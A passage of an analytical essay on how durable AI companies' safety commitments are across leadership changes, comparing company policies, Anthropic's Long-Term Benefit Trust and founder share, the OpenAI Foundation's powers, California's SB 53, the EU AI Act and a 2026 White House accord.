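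There is even less evidence for μ. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted about two and a half years, but it would be a mistake to calculate a rate from that case alone, because it drew attention by ending. A fair estimate would also include the commitments that companies kept with little notice.

Better estimates would need a list of safety commitments chosen without regard to how they turned out. For each one, researchers would record the exact wording, the date, every later change in wording or practice, and who was responsible at the time. μ would then be the number of commitments that ended for reasons unrelated to a leadership change, divided by the total years that all the commitments were in force.

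Estimating *q* is harder, because some promises would have ended even if the leader had stayed. At μ = 0.10, nearly 10% of promises end in any given year for other reasons. If half of all promises ended within a year of a leadership change, researchers would have to subtract the coincidental endings before attributing the rest to the change. They would also need internal records to identify leaders who resigned because the company had already given up on the promise. Even with ten leadership changes, five of them followed by the end of a promise, the 95% interval for the observed share would be roughly 19% to 81%.

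### Whether removable leaders keep their promises better

The possibility of removing a leader can also protect a safety commitment, even though leadership changes count as a danger in the formula. A chief executive who breaks a commitment may face few consequences unless someone can remove them. A founder with a majority of the votes might keep every commitment, but nobody inside the company can force them to.

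David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk's side in 2026, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. He said the board can properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers also asked him about their claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that, if this was true, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. This principle is reasonable because a safety review offers little protection if the chief executive can skip it whenever the result looks harmless.

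Directors can act on a broken promise only if they know about it. OpenAI's board depended on Altman for much of its information, but Tasha McCauley testified that it had "real doubts" about whether it could trust him.

Investors may want to remove a chief executive who delays a profitable model to keep a safety promise. Even a dismissal over safety helps only if the successor is more careful. Musk asked the court to remove Altman, but an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when the employee questioned the safety of Musk's own AGI plans, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

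The formula can show how strongly the threat of dismissal would have to deter founders from dropping promises. If protected founders leave at a rate of 0.05 a year and removable ones at 0.15, with *q* = 0.5 for both, the extra turnover adds 0.05 to the rate at which promises end. If protected founders drop promises for other reasons at a rate of 0.10, removable ones would have to do so at less than 0.05 for their promises to last longer. That is a lot to expect from a threat that boards rarely carry out. But if boards chose successors who agreed with the promise, *q* might fall to 0.2, and the extra turnover would then add almost nothing to the rate at which promises end.

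The debate over whether Altman's dismissal in November 2023 made AI safer raised similar questions. *Dialogue on the Claim* is an online discussion between two people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, held when Altman appeared to be moving to Microsoft. One thought the dismissal had clearly reduced the risk, because the people keenest to build AGI quickly would follow Altman into a slow corporate bureaucracy, and OpenAI would either focus more on safety or collapse. Either way, the company that was arguably leading the race would be out of it.

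The other participant expected Microsoft to give Altman more money, more independence and fewer restrictions. OpenAI had also been racing, but it had employed people who urged caution, and they might have had less influence at Microsoft. This participant also feared that the board's clumsy handling of the dismissal would discredit people who worried about AI risk. Companies and governments might then be less willing to adopt expensive safety measures on their advice.

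Both agreed that a lot depended on how productive the former OpenAI staff would be at Microsoft. They never found out, because Altman returned to OpenAI within days. A note added about 36 hours after the debate included the concession that the optimistic model had quickly lost support.

One commenter suggested that if Altman would never have accepted being fired, the board never really had power over him, and it was good for everyone to know that. Another thought the board had some power, but not enough to decide the outcome, and that this power was probably declining anyway. The second view fits the facts better, since the directors removed Altman but could not keep the staff.

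Outsiders learned from the crisis that OpenAI's board was a weaker safeguard than it had seemed, which was useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the company's promises. But the Superalignment team also lost its most influential advocate because of the attempt to hold Altman to account, and most of Kahn's sources thought the team had a harder time getting computing power afterward.

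## Which safety commitments can survive a change of leaders

A safety commitment is most likely to outlast a company's leaders when they need someone else's consent to change it. Laws come closest to meeting that condition. Company policies are among the easiest commitments to undo, and the special arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are somewhere between the two.

### Why anyone believes a promise

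Economists and political scientists have studied this as the commitment problem. People may mean a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later, and anyone who foresees this will not rely on the promise.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that people can gain by giving up options. A buyer who cannot pay more than a certain price is in a stronger bargaining position than one who merely refuses to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he applied the idea to companies. A company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it.

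Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning decision-maker who stays in office can have reason to break a promise. Suppose a government says it will never build flood defenses for houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway, because they foresee that once they live there, the government's best choice will be to protect them. A company that promises to stop at a dangerous threshold has a similar problem. When it reaches the threshold, the model is nearly ready, customers are waiting and competitors haven't stopped. A new chief executive has the same reasons to continue, and didn't make the original promise.

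Douglass North and Barry Weingast described a historical solution in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Before 1688, English kings often forced people to lend to them or repaid loans late. After the revolution that year, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its debts, and Parliament included many people with money to lend. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates fell. Later historians have questioned how much of this was due to the constitution. But the arrangement outlasted the people who made it, and lenders kept lending under Queen Anne and George I.

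These works suggest two ways to make a promise credible. One is to make breaking it expensive. If *G* is what a company would gain by breaking a promise, *L* what it would lose if caught, and *p* the chance of that happening, then even a selfish company keeps the promise when

*pL* > *G*

The other is to give someone else a veto, so that the company can't break the promise even if it is willing to pay. Four questions help to show how well a particular safeguard does either:

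- Who can undo it?
- What procedure do they have to follow?
- How fast could they do it?
- Who would notice?

The answers measure only how durable a safeguard is. A rule can be very hard to repeal and still require very little.

### Policies that a company can rewrite

OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's policy has required the board to approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a stricter process than many companies have. But the board can approve a change in a single meeting, and Anthropic broke no rule in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause even if other companies did not.

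*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, describes the old policy as a constraint that Anthropic imposed on itself and then removed. The essay considers five things that might make Anthropic delay its next training run: the scaling policy, customers, the companies that finance its computing power, public shareholders, and the trust. It argues that the first four have lost their force or never had any.

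That criticism of the policy is a little too harsh, because outsiders could at least see what Anthropic had changed. A published policy protects much less against neglect, because neglect leaves the text unchanged and only employees are likely to notice it.

### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

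This duty applies to whoever is on the board, so it survives a change of leaders. But it is too loose to protect any particular promise. Under Delaware law, directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. A new chief executive could drop a safety test and tell the board that humanity is better off if the company stays ahead of less careful competitors. Anthropic made much the same argument in February, and a court would probably not call it irrational.

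Few people can sue over how the company strikes this balance, either. Members of the public can't, even if the company's decision harms them. Shareholders can sue only if they own at least 2% of the company or, once its shares trade on an exchange, at least $2 million worth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion. An IPO would therefore let thousands of investors sue by lowering the threshold to $2 million, though most of them would probably care more about profits.

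Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes for a company to give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, it has required only the board's approval and a simple majority, unless the company's charter requires a larger majority.

Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report on their public purpose only every two years, and only to shareholders. Anthropic has promised to publish a report every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress on five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the trust. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. The report makes it harder for Anthropic to change its purpose unnoticed, but the company chose the goals and assesses its own progress.

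### Anthropic's trust and its founders' special share

Anthropic thought this legal form was not enough. It added a trust to commit itself to safety while still making money for investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people who have no financial interest in the company and whose right to choose its directors grows over time.

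The planned IPO adds another power, which belongs to the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Up to 49.9% on general matters | Nothing specified |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | Fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days |
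| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | The holder joins a competitor |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The plan was still preliminary in the autumn. Anthropic then filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. The founders' share does not exist until just before the offering closes.

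The founders' share of the vote will be far larger than their share of the company. According to Lichtenberg, each holds about 240 million Class A shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. The seven therefore own about 10% together. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the vote.

No single founder controls that vote. A majority of the continuing founders decides how to use it, so four must agree if all seven are present. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if they can't agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities. This would give him extra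 influence in such a deadlock.

This is better protection than one founder holding a majority of the votes. A founder with sole control, like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can privately change his mind and drop a promise. At Anthropic, at least four people have to change their minds. But they have worked together for years, and nothing about the February decision suggests that they disagreed.

#### What the trust can and cannot stop

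The trust acts through the board. It elects most of the directors, and they can replace the chief executive, who can stop a training run or a release. Popular AI, citing the filing, reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says that the trust can also block important decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the charter in force before the IPO required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This warning would give the directors elected by the trust time to object.

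This power can easily lapse through a vacancy. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats. Vas Narasimhan filled the last of the four on April 14, 2026, but Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May. All four seats were therefore occupied for less than seven weeks, and as of October 7 the trust had not replaced Kreps.

That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the same charter, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, but even if he had one, three votes out of six would not be enough to dismiss him. The trust could presumably have filled the empty seat at any time, but a new chief executive who wanted to abandon a promise in those months would have faced a board without a majority chosen by the trust.

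#### Who can change the trust

According to loops, the charter allows the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agree. But Anthropic, which has called the trust an experiment, included a "failsafe" in the trust agreement that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

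According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust after the IPO. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

Giving employees this role is a sensible check on the founders, who can't get rid of the trust alone. But it may not help much in the situation the trust exists for. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with him within days. If Anthropic's trust removed a popular founder over safety, the employees might well vote with the founders. They would also have a financial reason to, because the value of their shares would be at risk. Anyone who had left for a competitor in protest would no longer have a vote.

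Outsiders are at least more likely to notice a change than they were a few months ago. Both loops and the *Wall Street Journal* complained in October that the trust's rules were secret. The IPO filing included the trust and founder agreements as exhibits, so investors can now read them.

#### After the founders have gone

The founders' share will probably last for some years. Suppose that a founder who leaves the AI company also gives up a place in the company that holds the share, and that each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least five of the seven will have left within ten years is then about 10%. If each founder's annual chance of leaving is 10%, it rises to about 54%. Founders often leave in groups, as they did at xAI, so the chance of a sudden lapse is higher than the first estimate.

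KSL reports that once the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. This will slow down new shareholders trying to take over the seats that shareholders elect. The trust will keep choosing the majority of directors, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. If someone else got hold of the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public purpose.

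On paper, Anthropic has prepared unusually well for its founders' departure, but it is less certain that the trust would defend a specific safety commitment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its four trustees in October were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Trustees choose their own successors and serve terms of only a year, so the trust's priorities could change quickly without anyone amending a document.

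### What the OpenAI Foundation can do since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%, but the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove them at any time.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose this plan. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware published her conditions in a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California agreed a memorandum of understanding with the company. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, which is a much stricter rule than the ordinary duty to balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even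 if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee can act much faster than Anthropic's trust because it can halt a release without replacing anyone. A new chief executive would inherit the committee with that power intact and could not dissolve it by rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

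The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the Group's board, though he may observe its meetings. The conditions called for at least two directors to sit on only one of the boards within a year. Even so, most of the people supervising the business for the Foundation could also sit on the business's board. The Foundation's directors also choose its future directors, so no outside body could replace a complacent board.

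That leaves the attorneys general as the main outside check. They have real power over charities and would get advance notice of a major change. But they are elected officials with many other duties, and their successors may be less interested in AI. Private lawsuits are an unreliable substitute; Elon Musk's, for example, failed because he sued too late.

The Foundation can legally dismiss a chief executive, as the old board did in November 2023, but the restructuring didn't give it a way to make employees stay. A decision to stop one release may be easier to sustain than a dismissal, because employees would have less reason to leave over a delay.

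### Laws in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

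The developer still writes the framework and may change it, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. A new chief executive can therefore legally weaken the company's promises, but can't legally ignore them while leaving the old text on the website. This addresses the quiet neglect that company policies allow, provided that someone inside the company reports it or the state investigates.

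The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only California's attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. In the inequality above, *L* is far too small to matter unless there are many violations or the embarrassment of a court case hurts the company much more than the fine.

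SB 53's future depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his administration has wanted Congress to override them. Neither effort had displaced the California law by early 2026.

The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2, 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of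 $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about a release.

The requirement to write a safety framework comes from a code of practice published alongside the act, not from the act itself. Companies that sign the code must share their framework with the EU's AI Office and follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign the code, or leaves it under new management, must still show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

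Legislators can also change their minds. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act, those on high-risk uses, after complaints from industry. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to any change, and a chief executive can only lobby them.

### The White House accord

The most recent commitments have much weaker backing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

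The accord had no deadlines at first, but a federal task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by the companies' boards are due in January.

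Faisal points out that missing a date carries no penalty. Any of the six companies could stop taking part at any time, and the arrival of a new chief executive would be a convenient moment to do so. But each has reason to stay, because the administration and five competitors would notice if it left, and the government buys and regulates its products.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned between the signing and the December meeting, and the company was still among the participants. This one case is weak evidence that commitments can survive a change of leaders, because Huang was back in the job by the meeting and nothing had yet come due.

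An outside auditor could be the most useful part of the accord, because someone who sees inside a company each year can tell whether it follows its own policy, which the public can't. But if management can replace an auditor it dislikes and keep the report private, a new leader could remove this safeguard about as easily as they could drop a company policy.

The accord also depends on leaders in Washington. A later president could ignore it, or this one could lose interest. It is a public promise with a schedule, but it is not yet binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it so.

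### Should safety promises be hard to change?

A serious argument against more rigid safety commitments is that AI changes so quickly that a rule written in 2023 may require the wrong test by 2026. A company could spend months checking for a danger that has turned out to be minor and have less time for one nobody foresaw. Its safety staff might want to change the rule and be unable to. Anthropic gave the ambiguity of its tests as one reason for its February decision.

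A second danger of giving outsiders a veto is that they may use it badly. The protection that lets them resist a reckless chief executive also lets them resist a sensible one. Jesse Fried, a law professor, described the danger of misuse to Fortune (2026) using the example of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that Unilever owned until 2025. Its independent directors had power over its social mission, and Unilever could not easily remove them. After the brand decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" and had assumed that nobody would copy it. Fortune compares the arrangement to OpenAI's structure before 2025.

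This objection is convincing against promises that nobody can amend, but much weaker against those that take time to amend. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules could take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Two years would be far too long for AI, where a model can be out of date in six months. But a company could announce that any loosening of its safety framework will take effect 60 or 90 days after it publishes the new text and its reasons for the change, while any tightening will take effect at once.

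Such a delay has a cost, because some changes are improvements. Let *s* be the share of loosening changes that are sensible, *v* the monthly value of a sensible one, and *h* the monthly harm from a bad one. Each month of delay is worth having if

(1 − *s*)*h* > *sv*

If 80% of changes are sensible, a delay is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than four times as much harm per month as a sensible one does good. That is quite plausible when the bad change removes a safeguard against a catastrophe and the sensible one saves some testing time. It is less plausible for changes to paperwork, so the delay should apply only to the commitments that matter most. The calculation leaves out the main benefit of advance notice, which is that some bad changes would never happen once employees, directors and regulators had seen them.

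SB 53 requires companies to publish changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days after making them, so the public may learn of a weaker framework after the company has released a model under it. Requiring publication before the change would give outsiders a chance to object and still leave the decision with the company.

Advance notice is also especially useful when leaders change. New chief executives often want to act in their first weeks, when the board is reluctant to contradict the person it has just chosen. A fixed delay would give directors time to find out what the old promise was for, and the people who wrote it time to explain.

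### How the safeguards compare

The table lists safeguards from hardest to easiest to undo. The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgment, and a safeguard near the top may still require little.

| Safeguard | Who can undo it | Procedure | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | New legislation | Usually a year or more | Everyone |
| 2. California's SB 53 | State lawmakers or Congress; a court could also block it | New law or a lawsuit | Months or longer | Everyone |
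| 3. OpenAI Foundation's powers and the states' conditions | The Foundation's board, if the attorneys general do not object | Governance change with advance notice | Probably months | The attorneys general first |
| 4. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders and employees together, or the trust with other shareholders | Supermajority or special class votes | Probably weeks or months | Investors and readers of public filings |
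| 5. Public benefit corporation status | The board and holders of most votes | Charter amendment | Weeks | Shareholders and the public |
| 6. White House accord | Each company for itself, or the administration | None | At once | The task force and the other signers |
| 7. Company safety policy | Management or the board | Internal approval | Days | Readers, if the company publishes the change; otherwise mainly staff |
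| 8. Founder voting control | The founder, or several founders acting together | None | At once | Possibly nobody until the promise is gone |
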